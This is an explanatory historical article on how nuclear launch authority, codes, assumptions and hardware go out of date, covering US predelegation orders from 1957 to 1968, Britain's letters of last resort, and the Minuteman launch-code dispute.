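# Long-lived military automation and the risk of outdated launch authority and unchanged codes

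## What can go out of date in a military system

Long-lived military automation is equipment that carries out part of a military decision by fixed steps and stays in service for decades. Examples include missile-warning computers, the panels from which crews launch missiles, and the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Such equipment can outlast the circumstances it was designed for. For example, a launch panel installed in 1970 might compare an entered code with a stored value and, if the two match, pass a command to a missile. Fifty years later, the panel could still work as reliably as when it was new, and a technician who tested it would find no fault, even though the state that the missile threatened has broken up, a different headquarters now has the right to give the order, and hundreds of retired officers remember the code.

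Most of the documented cases come from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. The American system combines equipment of different ages. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems. They include a flying command post based on a Boeing 747 that the Air Force first received in the 1970s, and warning satellites that date from 2011 onwards. Age alone is a poor guide to danger because authority, codes, assumptions and hardware go out of date at different rates and with different signs.

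### Four kinds of ageing

Launch authority is the right to order nuclear use, as distinct from the technical ability to carry it out. An order that grants this right usually stays in force until someone withdraws it. It becomes stale authority when the conditions or people that justified it are gone but the permission remains. The sign of stale authority is that nobody now in office has read the order and confirmed it. An old order that someone has confirmed is not stale. For example, the rule that only the US president may order nuclear use dates from 1948, and a Defense Department report to Congress reaffirmed it in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, 2025). *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's account for the Federation of American Scientists, also describes a weaker kind of renewal, in which guidance on how to use nuclear weapons passes from one president to the next and each new president either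 keeps or replaces it.

Codes go out of date when people who know them change jobs. Each officer who leaves still knows the code, so the number of people who could use it grows while the number entitled to use it does not. A code is out of date if someone who knew it has left since it was last changed. Code change, the scheduled replacement of codes, makes the old knowledge useless. In an interview for *Deter and defend* (Audit, 2017), a maintenance sergeant at Minot Air Force Base compared the yearly change there to updating a password.

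Outdated assumptions are harder to spot because they can cause errors without any part breaking. Every warning program assumes what an attack will look like, and that assumption can be right for thirty years and then fail. A ballistic warhead follows a predictable path, so warning teams can estimate early where it will land. Some nuclear-armed states are now developing hypersonic glide vehicles, which can change course after they leave the booster rocket, and Knight-Boyle expects that warning teams would probably be unable to predict their targets. A program that assumed a ballistic path would predict the wrong point of impact even if the radar worked perfectly and the arithmetic was correct.

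Procedures also contain assumptions. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Jacobson (2018) in *Q&A* that the American launch protocol took shape in the early 1960s around missiles that could arrive in 30 minutes, or 15 from a submarine. He said it also assumed that the leader at the top would be sane. In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) argues that designers built today's command systems in a particular context with particular expectations, and that governments should be ready to check whether those expectations still hold.

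Ageing hardware is easy to notice. The War Zone's *USAF Replaces Bulky Tape Cartridges for Loading Launch Codes into ICBMs* describes cartridges that weigh about 45 pounds and hold the data for one missile each. The replacement weighs 20 pounds and serves twelve missiles. An officer at Malmstrom Air Force Base told Park, in *The Code to Nuclear Security*, that his unit still used some equipment from the 1960s. Lost expertise is harder to see. It shows when a repair depends on one person close to retirement, or when staff all follow a step in a manual that none of them can explain.

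Replacing old hardware can fix one weakness but introduce another. Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button* that Air Force code handlers speak of "protection through antiquity", because most modern computers cannot connect to the launch equipment. Knight-Boyle expects the risk of cyberattack to grow as the United States modernises its command systems.

A search for what has gone out of date also needs to cover rules and people, not mainly hardware. The political scientist Peter Feaver divides nuclear command into hardware, "software" (rules and procedures, such as who holds which codes) and "wetware" (the people). In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), he told the US Senate that past reviews had found faulty equipment, but had more often found trouble with rules and people. Some rules had unintended effects. Some units had quietly worked around cumbersome procedures, and their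 superiors did not fully understand the result. If that pattern holds, inspecting the equipment alone will miss most of what has gone out of date.

### Positive and negative control

Whether a safeguard has aged badly depends on its purpose, and nuclear safeguards have two purposes that conflict. Positive control is assurance that forces will use their weapons when they receive a proper order. Negative control is assurance that nobody will use them otherwise. Specialists call the conflict the always/never dilemma. (Official usage is looser. The Air Force officers in Wiese's article call the negative side "nuclear surety", while the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, uses "positive control" for keeping weapons out of the wrong hands as well.)

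American officials quantify both the safety of nuclear weapons and the reliability of the process for using them. The handbook requires that, in normal conditions, the chance of a weapon detonating before it receives its enabling and arming signals not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. For a credible accident, such as a fire or a crash, the limit is one in a million. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, also uses the probability that crews will receive a valid order and take every step needed to commit a weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* explains that measuring this probability requires tests of the whole chain, from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon.

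Steps that help ensure weapons can be launched when needed tend to weaken safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized launch, and vice versa. Under predelegation, which President Eisenhower used from 1957, a president gives commanders advance authority to launch under stated conditions. An enemy can then no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders, but more people could fire by mistake. Arceneaux argues that states that delegate early in a crisis endanger stability. A coded lock has the opposite effect, since it stops a thief but also stops a loyal crew that has lost contact with headquarters. Tighter restrictions do not always give more control, however. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which restrictions push subordinates into workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

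Feaver says that the right balance between the two depends on the strategic situation and on technology, so leaders should never treat the problem as solved. A lock or a delegation of authority that made sense against one enemy can be wrong against the next, even if the device or document hasn't changed. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) argues that the right demands on such a system differ from those of the Cold War, and he urges governments not to carry forward dangerous features that planners once considered necessary.

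### How a US launch order travels

The outline of the American procedure is public, although many details are secret. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists four functions: detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and advisers, sending an authenticated decision to the forces, and keeping control of surviving forces.

Warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once. Ground radars, which rely on a different physical principle, can pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch. Staff at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation, compare the satellite and radar data and report how confident they are. More senior officials then join a call, and someone connects the president if the evidence warrants it.

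The president can choose from a book of prepared strike options, ask for a new option if time allows, or wait. Advisers may object, but the president doesn't need anyone's consent. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to decide. Blair put the figure at roughly six.

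The need for haste is the most contested assumption in the arrangement. Knight-Boyle writes that the system still works as its designers set it up in the Cold War, when the fear was a massive Soviet surprise attack. Critics conclude that the system could rush a president into a war over a false alarm. Defenders, whose case the Congressional Research Service also sets out, reply that a president can always choose to wait, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The defenders are right that nothing in the procedure compels a launch, but it remains unclear whether a frightened president with six minutes to decide would wait, and equipment tests cannot settle that.

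After making a decision, the president uses a code on a personal card to prove his or her identity to the command centre, most likely the one at the Pentagon. Officers there turn the decision into an emergency action message, an authenticated order to the nuclear forces that is reportedly only about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and two sorts of code, one to show that the order is genuine and one to unlock the weapons. Crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare it with the message.

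Crews of the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, then enable their missiles with the code they have received and turn their keys together at the appointed time. Each two-person crew that does so casts one launch vote. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to launch them. One rogue crew therefore cannot launch alone, which is negative control, and three crews that refuse cannot prevent a launch, which is positive control. The rules for blocking a launch also serve both kinds of control. Park reports that other crews can send an inhibit code to stop an erroneous launch, and Wiese reports that several crews together can override one that tries to stop an authorised launch. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

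### Codes that do different jobs

The launch procedure relies on several codes, although popular accounts describe "the launch codes" as a single secret that the president carries. The harm from an outdated code depends on which one it is.

An authentication code proves that an order came from someone entitled to give it. The president's card holds one, and Knight-Boyle stresses that it only confirms who is speaking. The codes that crews check against their sealed cards serve the same purpose further down the chain of command. A thief with a valid authentication code might pass as a legitimate commander, but the code alone would not unlock anything.

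An enable code makes a missile ready to accept a launch command. An Air Force code controller quoted by Wiese compared enabling to cocking a single-action pistol, which does not fire the gun but lets the trigger work. Without the code, nothing happens when a crew turns its keys. This safeguard works only if the crew does not already know the code, which is why it matters whether Minuteman crews once worked with a code of eight zeros. Blair (2015) maintains that they did, and the Air Force denies it.

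A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. Feaver describes its use on weapons stationed in remote places near possible battlefields, where theft or seizure was a concern. PALs and enable systems differ partly in where the lock sits. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists PALs among the features of the warhead, and the enabling systems for long-range missiles and bomber weapons among the features of the wider weapon system. The department's later handbook blurs this distinction, as some popular accounts do, by defining PALs to include equipment outside the weapon.

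None of these codes confers authority. An officer may know a PAL code without being authorized to use it, or hold a valid order without having the code. An arsenal can therefore have current codes and outdated orders, or the reverse, so a review that checks only one of them is incomplete.

"Fifty-year-old authority and unchanged codes" describes a hazard, not an established fact about any arsenal today. For American land-based missiles, public evidence suggests that the codes do change. Noffsinger (2024) reports in *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change* that the Air Force replaces the launch, enable and encryption material of its Minuteman III force every year. Until 2024, maintenance teams had to visit 450 launch sites to do this, which created a security risk because sites stood open during the work. Crews can now send the new codes from their control centres, which by the Air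 Force's count avoids 75 days a year of open sites. Other countries' practice is much harder to judge. Wellerstein notes that the United States has released more about its nuclear command than any other nuclear power, so the lack of public information elsewhere is weak evidence either way.

### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Nearly all the older systems in this history are rule-based. Engineers wrote down in advance which output follows from which input, such as passing on the enable command if the code matches or launching if two votes arrive. Artificial intelligence (AI) now usually means a learned system. Its makers assemble examples and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit, and nobody writes the resulting rule.

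Both rule-based and learned programs can go out of date. A rule-based program repeats its original behaviour until someone rewrites it. A learned program often stays fixed too once training ends, and it becomes unreliable when conditions in the field stop resembling its training examples. Outdated assumptions are easier to find in a rule-based program if it is well documented, because an engineer can point to the line of a warning program that assumes a ballistic path. In a learned system, the same assumption may be spread across millions of numbers, and engineers mostly have to find it by testing. The advantage of written rules shrinks as manuals go missing and the people who understood the rules retire.

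Removing people from a launch decision does not require AI. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a launch sequence without a human element had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that this was foolhardy.

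## Launch authority given in advance, from 1957

In the 1950s American leaders prepared for the loss of a president by giving the launch decision to other people rather than to a machine. In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved secret guidelines that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him if an attack left them no time or means to ask. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both kept the orders that grew out of those guidelines, and Johnson's advisers did not tell him the orders were dangerous until October 1968.

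### Why Eisenhower delegated

Eisenhower first gave advance authority for air defence, where the shortage of time was most obvious. Bombers might reach American territory before anyone could consult the president, so in 1956 he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against them. He thought this a fairly small concession, because he considered weapons that exploded high in the air or far out at sea, against military targets, "a very much less serious matter" than weapons that destroyed cities.

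He also worried about broken communications. In 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, drafted an order for the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the text, much of it still censored, which describes the delegation as an emergency measure, needed because an attack might cut commanders off. A Soviet strike on Washington might also kill the president and everyone else entitled to order a launch.

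The drafting took more than three years. Eisenhower asked for a policy in March 1956, approved the guidelines in May 1957 and approved orders to individual commanders in late 1959, according to *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), published by the National Security Archive, a private research group that obtains secret government records. At a meeting in June 1958, he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would learn of the orders and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that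 each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to the deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, that the wording must not give commanders licence, and told him to meet them in person so that they all understood it the same way. Revisions continued until May 1960. On this evidence the orders were sound when new, because Eisenhower knew their contents and had argued over the phrasing.

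### What the orders allowed

The commanders who received the authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The actions they could take depended on the kind of attack. The summary below follows the National Security Archive's account of the guidelines and of a memorandum that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Johnson in September 1964.

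| Attack | What a commander could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers heading for the United States, or submarines about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | No duty to consult the president first |
| Major attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces | Had to make every effort to reach the president that was compatible with preserving the command; no automatic strike on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
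| Strategic attack on the United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory (the head of the Strategic Air Command) | Only if nobody could reach the president or a successor |

The limits were looser in Europe than they appear because, as Burr points out, the orders mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander there could have responded with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but NATO planning relied on early nuclear use, and he did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.

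Each commander also had to make sure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and the authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president again. Eisenhower insisted that a commander who retaliated must know for a fact that a nuclear attack had struck the continental United States. The order to the Atlantic commander, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, seems to set a weaker test. He was to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them in an emergency. If he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that an attack had occurred. Several pages are missing from the released copy and may have contained further checks. Under the released text, a loss of communication counts as evidence of an attack, which is safe only if links rarely fail for ordinary reasons.

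The Atlantic order also told the commander to warn his crewed retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This let him call off the attack if he had misread the silence. The precaution was useful for bombers, but missiles could not be recalled after launch, so it lost value as retaliation came to rely more on missiles.

The released text sets no expiry date for the orders. The authority to act ended when communications were restored, but the standing permission remained in place for the next emergency until a president changed it.

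### Further delegation in the Pacific

At a conference in December 1958, Eisenhower said that his commanders should not pass the authority down to lower officers, such as the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. The claim that the authority was passed down without his approval in the Pacific rests mainly on one witness, Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command there for the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers.

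In an interview reposted as *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), Ellsberg said that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, had delegated his authority to the Seventh Fleet and other commanders, who had delegated it further. He said that Felt's headquarters was out of touch with Washington for part of every day, and that subordinates who lost contact with their own superiors might believe they were authorised. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (The Press, 1977) reports an earlier, similar account by Ellsberg, about a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China.

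A major's feeling that he could launch is weaker evidence than a written order, and it may show confusion at Kunsan more than any decision by Felt. But Ellsberg has a good record on the wider point. He said in 1977 that Eisenhower had delegated authority and that Kennedy and Johnson had renewed it, and the documents released in 1998 proved him right. His statement came about six years before what Burr believes may be the first published scholarly reference to the practice. If Ellsberg was also right about Felt, either the admiral had a permission from Washington that is still secret or he had gone beyond what Eisenhower wanted. Felt would probably also have broken the rule against showing the orders to anyone else.

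A later document partly supports Ellsberg's account. When the Pentagon reissued the orders in 1968, it specified how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable. These rules covered the Pacific commander, among others, so by then the government expected the authority to move down at least one step. But a controlled line of succession at one headquarters is much narrower than the chain of delegations Ellsberg described.

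Ellsberg also said that communications in the Pacific later improved, "but the delegations never changed". If so, this was a clear case of outdated authority, since the daily outages were the reason for the delegation, which stayed in force after they were fixed. The outages would have been dangerous under a rule like the Atlantic one, because commanders could have mistaken a routine radio failure for the silence that permitted them to assume an attack.

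### Kennedy and Johnson keep the orders

On 30 January 1961, ten days after John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the orders stand, so they remained in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and 1962 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a commander had more reason than usual to expect an attack.

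It is hard to say whether Kennedy confirmed the orders or merely failed to cancel them. Burr calls his inaction a tacit reaffirmation. Kennedy knew at least roughly what he had inherited, which is better than leaving in force an order that nobody in office has read. But he was new to the presidency and had just received a warning, and leaving the orders in place did not necessarily mean he thought they were right. Officials afterwards treated his inaction as approval.

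Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara turned against predelegation in January 1963. He told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. The National Security Archive suggests that the Cuban crisis may have changed his mind, since the Air Force had test-fired a long-range missile during it. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the same orders. Censors have removed the one observation he attached, so the reason for his reversal is unknown.

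Johnson's revision of the orders was mostly editorial. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that the Joint Chiefs showed him a simplified text on 4 March 1964, when the orders were already code-named Furtherance. He approved it on 26 March, on the understanding that it was "basically the same" as what Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued.

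An aide's notes of the 4 March meeting show that the people in the room were unsure even about the succession. If commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would take charge, or McNamara if there was no vice president. The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination. By law, the Speaker of the House was next in line. Burr thinks that Johnson and his advisers were following the military chain of command, in which the secretary of defense comes after the president. In an emergency, both McNamara and the Speaker might have had a claim to give a commander orders.

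Secrecy made an open review almost impossible. During the 1964 election campaign the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about commanders' authority over nuclear weapons, and Johnson denied that they had any. Bundy advised Johnson on 22 September to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Burr notes that even within the government, specialists who wrote top secret studies on the weaknesses of nuclear command could not discuss the advance authorisations. They were the people best placed to notice that the orders no longer suited the forces.

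### Furtherance, October 1968

The correction came near the end of Johnson's presidency. Officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon had exchanged papers about the orders from 1965 to 1967, and most of those papers are still withheld. On 25 September 1968 Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, wrote a memorandum recommending changes to the orders. He presented the changes to the president in the Cabinet Room on 14 October, during a day of meetings mainly about Vietnam.

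The discussion takes up fewer than two hundred words in the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting*. Clifford began by explaining that the orders covered the release of nuclear weapons if the president had been killed or could not be found, and that their purpose was to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. He then recommended three changes:

- Under the former orders, an attack on the United States would bring a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Under the new ones the response could go to either country, but not both, and it could be limited. Clifford's reason was that an attack might be small or accidental.
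- Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The existing plan called for a nuclear answer.
- Commanders would receive two documents where they had previously had one.

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he had consulted the chiefs and the commanders, and he recommended approval. Three other senior officers concurred, and the notes record no objection. Johnson approved the new orders the next day.

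Burr's reading goes slightly further than the notes. He describes the old response as "automatic", while Clifford said only that the former orders called for it. Burr also writes that a conventional attack would have led to a full-scale nuclear counter-attack. Clifford said that the planned response to a conventional attack was nuclear, but not how large it would be. Neither point changes the main finding that, if the president was dead or missing, the orders still in force on the day of the meeting would have sent nuclear weapons against a country that might have had nothing to do with the attack.

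The official edition, the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, can't be used to check this because it still omits the paragraphs that contain the three changes. Its list of participants includes Secretary of State Dean Rusk, but he probably missed the discussion. According to a footnote, he reached the White House at 2:45 p.m., about an hour after the meeting began.

It is puzzling that the orders included both countries, because the 1959 text authorised retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack", which should have excluded a country that took no part. The most likely explanation is that a commander could carry out the order only by using the existing war plan. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the overall American plan for nuclear war, drawn up in 1960, provided for one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. General David Shoup,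 the head of the Marine Corps, objected that this was unfair to China if it had done nothing to provoke the attack. The next version let the president withhold attacks on particular countries. Burr infers that the Furtherance orders of 1964 did not explicitly instruct commanders to do the same when the president was gone. Too little of the orders and the war plan has yet been released to settle how they fitted together.

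On this reading, planners fixed the fault in the war plan in the early 1960s, but it remained in the emergency orders for several more years. Other assumptions had also changed. The Soviet Union had acquired a force that could survive an American strike and retaliate, so a full attack on it would lead to the ruin of the United States. In 1967, NATO ministers moved away from an automatic nuclear response to conventional attack. Moscow and Beijing, which the 1959 orders treated as a single "Sino-Soviet Bloc", had been quarrelling openly for years, although nobody in the notes mentions this.

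The second document was a summary of American nuclear agreements with foreign governments, dated 8 October 1968. Such agreements go out of date faster than a grant of authority does. Since an earlier list in 1961, for example, France had left NATO's military structure and American forces had lost their bases there. With the list in a separate document, the Pentagon could in principle update it without revising the orders, though Clifford gave no reason for the change.

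The Pentagon briefed the commanders on the new orders on 4 November, and the Joint Chiefs then set a date for them to take effect, which remains secret. It is also unclear what a "limited response" would have involved. Burr thinks that Johnson's advisers may have wanted options that the war plan could not yet provide, since President Nixon was still pressing the Pentagon for limited options in 1974, as was President Carter in 1980. The 1968 review removed the worst instruction, but if Burr is right, it left commanders with an option that would have been hard to carry out.

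Even with these gaps, Furtherance is the clearest documented case of a government finding that its launch orders were out of date and correcting them. The fault was in the text of the orders; no equipment had failed and no commander had misused his authority. The government made the change nine years after it first issued orders to commanders.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain has a similar problem, because a submarine on patrol might outlast the government that sent it. Each new prime minister must therefore decide afresh what the submarines should do after a nuclear attack. When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, one of his first duties was to write four identical letters by hand, one to the commander of each nuclear-missile submarine. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) explains that a commander may open his letter only if a nuclear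 attack on Britain has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. The navy locks each letter in a safe inside another safe and destroys the previous prime minister's letters unopened.

Nobody outside the process knows what the letters contain. Researchers usually list four choices: retaliate, do not retaliate, let the commander decide, or place the submarine under an ally's command. Il Post names the ally as the United States or Canada, while Forces News names the United States or Australia, and either version may be guesswork. tompashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* quotes a reply in which the Ministry of Defence says it has no such information and does not keep letters after they are replaced.

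The British and American arrangements differ most in what happens if a new leader does nothing. Eisenhower's orders stayed in force when Kennedy did nothing to change them. A new British prime minister has to write instructions, so cannot inherit a predecessor's decision without noticing.

Even so, the old letters remain in force until the new ones reach the submarines. The London Economic carries the historian Peter Hennessy's account of the change of government in 1997. One submarine had put to sea just before Tony Blair became prime minister, and for nearly three months it carried the letter in which John Major, his defeated predecessor, had decided what it should do after a nuclear attack. Hennessy says that Blair was "quite exercised" about this.

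The British practice also prevents the kind of check that worked in 1968, when Clifford and Rostow read the old American orders, compared them with current policy and told the president that they were dangerous. No later adviser can read the sealed letters, so a badly worded one would stay in the safe until a commander opened it or the next prime minister replaced it. Il Post reports that senior officers offer each new prime minister several drafts, which may prevent some mistakes, but the prime minister can ignore them all.

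### Arguments for and against

The main argument for predelegation is that it deters an attack on the leadership, because killing a few people in one city would no longer prevent retaliation. Portal Obronny's *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne* gives this reason for the British letters.

Orders given in advance deter an enemy only if it knows or suspects that they exist. Britain is open about the existence of its letters and keeps only their contents secret. The United States hid its orders, and Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority, so any deterrence must have come from Soviet guesses that the orders existed. The American orders make more sense as a way to keep the forces usable after a strike on Washington, which is the purpose Clifford described to Johnson.

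Burr also argues that these orders, because they were written in calm conditions, could restrain commanders. Without guidance, a general losing a battle in Germany might strike the Soviet Union itself. Eisenhower instructed commanders in that position to attack only the forces in front of them unless the United States was also under attack. But Burr doubts that Soviet leaders would have cooperated in keeping such a war limited, and the first American war plans, which called for a single massive blow, also worked against limiting it.

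Bundy and McNamara raised the main objections to advance authority. A commander under attack sees only part of the situation, may have lost contact for a harmless reason, and could turn a local battle or an accident into a general war. Coded locks, introduced from 1962, were a technical check on commanders who did not hold the codes. The Soviet Union later gave part of its own advance authority to a machine, Perimeter, which raised the same fear of mistaking an accident for an attack.

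The case for delegation therefore depends largely on whether a successful strike on the leadership is more likely than a commander's error, and the answer can change while the orders stay the same. Better communications weaken the case by making commanders less likely to lose contact. Plans to keep a lawful successor alive, which the United States developed in detail under Carter and Reagan, also weaken it. The British letters are easier to defend than Eisenhower's orders in this respect, because a hidden submarine can wait and look for signs that the state has gone, whereas the American commander might have had only minutes. According to Portal Obronny, one test may be whether the submarine can still pick up BBC Radio 4.

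### What is known about its survival

There is less public evidence about the orders after 1968. Johnson's staff appear to have passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, but no released document shows whether Richard Nixon kept the orders, changed them or dropped them. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had heard Nixon renewed them with modifications, but this is hearsay. In his 2017 interview, also published in Naked Capitalism's *U.S. Military Planned First Strike* (2017), he said that every Cold War president through Reagan had delegated launch authority, though he did not know the details since then. Bruce Blair's research, which the National Security Archive cites, also suggests that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s.

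When the Archive released its first documents in March 1998, a senior official of President Clinton's National Security Council refused to comment. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of predelegation still existed. It did not say which elements, so the remark could refer to anything from a narrow air-defence rule to authority over long-range missiles.

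In 2001 the Defense Department apparently opposed the full release of Eisenhower's instructions because some of the text related to war plans then in effect. That may mean a provision more than forty years old was still in use, or only that the old and new plans shared some details worth keeping secret. Burr wrote in 2012 that it was still not publicly known whether predelegation survived in some form or had been replaced by the plans for protecting successors.

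The Defense Department said in 2024 that only the president may order nuclear use. That statement could be true even if a commander held orders that a president had given in advance, because the authority would still be the president's.

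## Locks and launch codes, from 1962

Eisenhower's advance orders set out who could use nuclear weapons if the president was out of reach, but they could not physically stop someone who ignored them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe that kept each weapon from working until someone entered the right number. The Minuteman missiles in the United States had a separate unlocking device, and until 1977 their crews could operate it without a code from outside. Bruce Blair, who served in one of those crews, said the code was eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress this was false. The documents support most of Blair's account, although the denial may also be true in a narrow sense.

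### Kennedy's order for the weapons in Europe

By 1961 American and allied forces held American nuclear weapons across Western Europe, and the Berlin crisis heightened Kennedy's concern about controlling them. On 31 August he asked Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, for urgent measures to strengthen that control, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, an OpEdNews repost of a National Security Archive briefing. Kennedy also appears to have written a later memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, urging officials to press on with the "permissive link" so that it might take effect during the crisis. This device became the permissive action link (PAL).

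Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, now filed with the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four purposes that such a lock might serve, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle
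- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought existing measures already partly achieved the first purpose. The available locks could not fully achieve the last one, which he believed would require weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tampered with them.

Steven Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who has studied these locks, concludes in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. He points out that Congress worried about weapons in allied hands, and that the Pentagon wanted to station small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where an invading army might overrun them. His conclusion goes a little too far, since Wiesner's list includes unauthorised use by American troops in the field. But Bellovin is right that missile crews inside the United States were not the concern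 in 1962.

Wiesner offered five programmes of increasing size. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. The largest covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and Wiesner expected it to take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962. The following March, the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority.

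At first, bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get a simple electromechanical lock with a preset number, and some other weapons would use combination locks until something better was ready. Wiesner saw that the effect would depend more on who held the number than on the lock. If the American officer guarding a weapon knew it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before and the officer would be under no tighter control, but if only a distant headquarters knew it, the weapon would be useless until a message got through. The same lock could therefore give strict central control or almost none, depending on rules that could be changed without changing the hardware.

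Memorandum 160 covered weapons in NATO commands, so it did not apply to Minuteman, which stood in silos in the American Midwest and West. More than a year later, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision on PALs for that missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. Minuteman instead had an enable system, which, unlike a PAL, would not have protected a warhead removed from the missile.

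### The claim of eight zeros

The dispute began when Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, described a conversation with McNamara, the former defense secretary. McNamara told him that he had personally seen to it that Minuteman was fitted with special locks, which he considered essential. When Blair replied that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination, McNamara said, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." By Blair's account, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had quietly set the combination to zeros because it feared the locks would interfere with a wartime order.

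Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, for some of that time in a launch centre in Montana, according to the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*. He therefore witnessed how crews set the panel in those years, but his account of SAC's motives and of what it did in the 1960s is second-hand. McNamara's outrage shows that he believed the locks worked, but he could not confirm how crews had set them. Blair also called the Minuteman devices PALs, an error that puzzled Bellovin because he respected Blair's other work.

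A less careful version of the story spread in December 2013. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) treated the European PALs and the Minuteman code as one system and reported that SAC had reset "all 50" missiles almost as soon as McNamara left office. Fifty is the size of one squadron, whereas Blair put the whole force at 1,000. The longest period that fits his account, 1962 to 1977, is fifteen years, not twenty.

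The House Armed Services Committee then asked the Pentagon whether the reports were true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relies on correspondence seen by *Foreign Policy* magazine. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Pentagon also described enabling and launching as "separate and distinct processes" and said that the launch centres did not store the codes.

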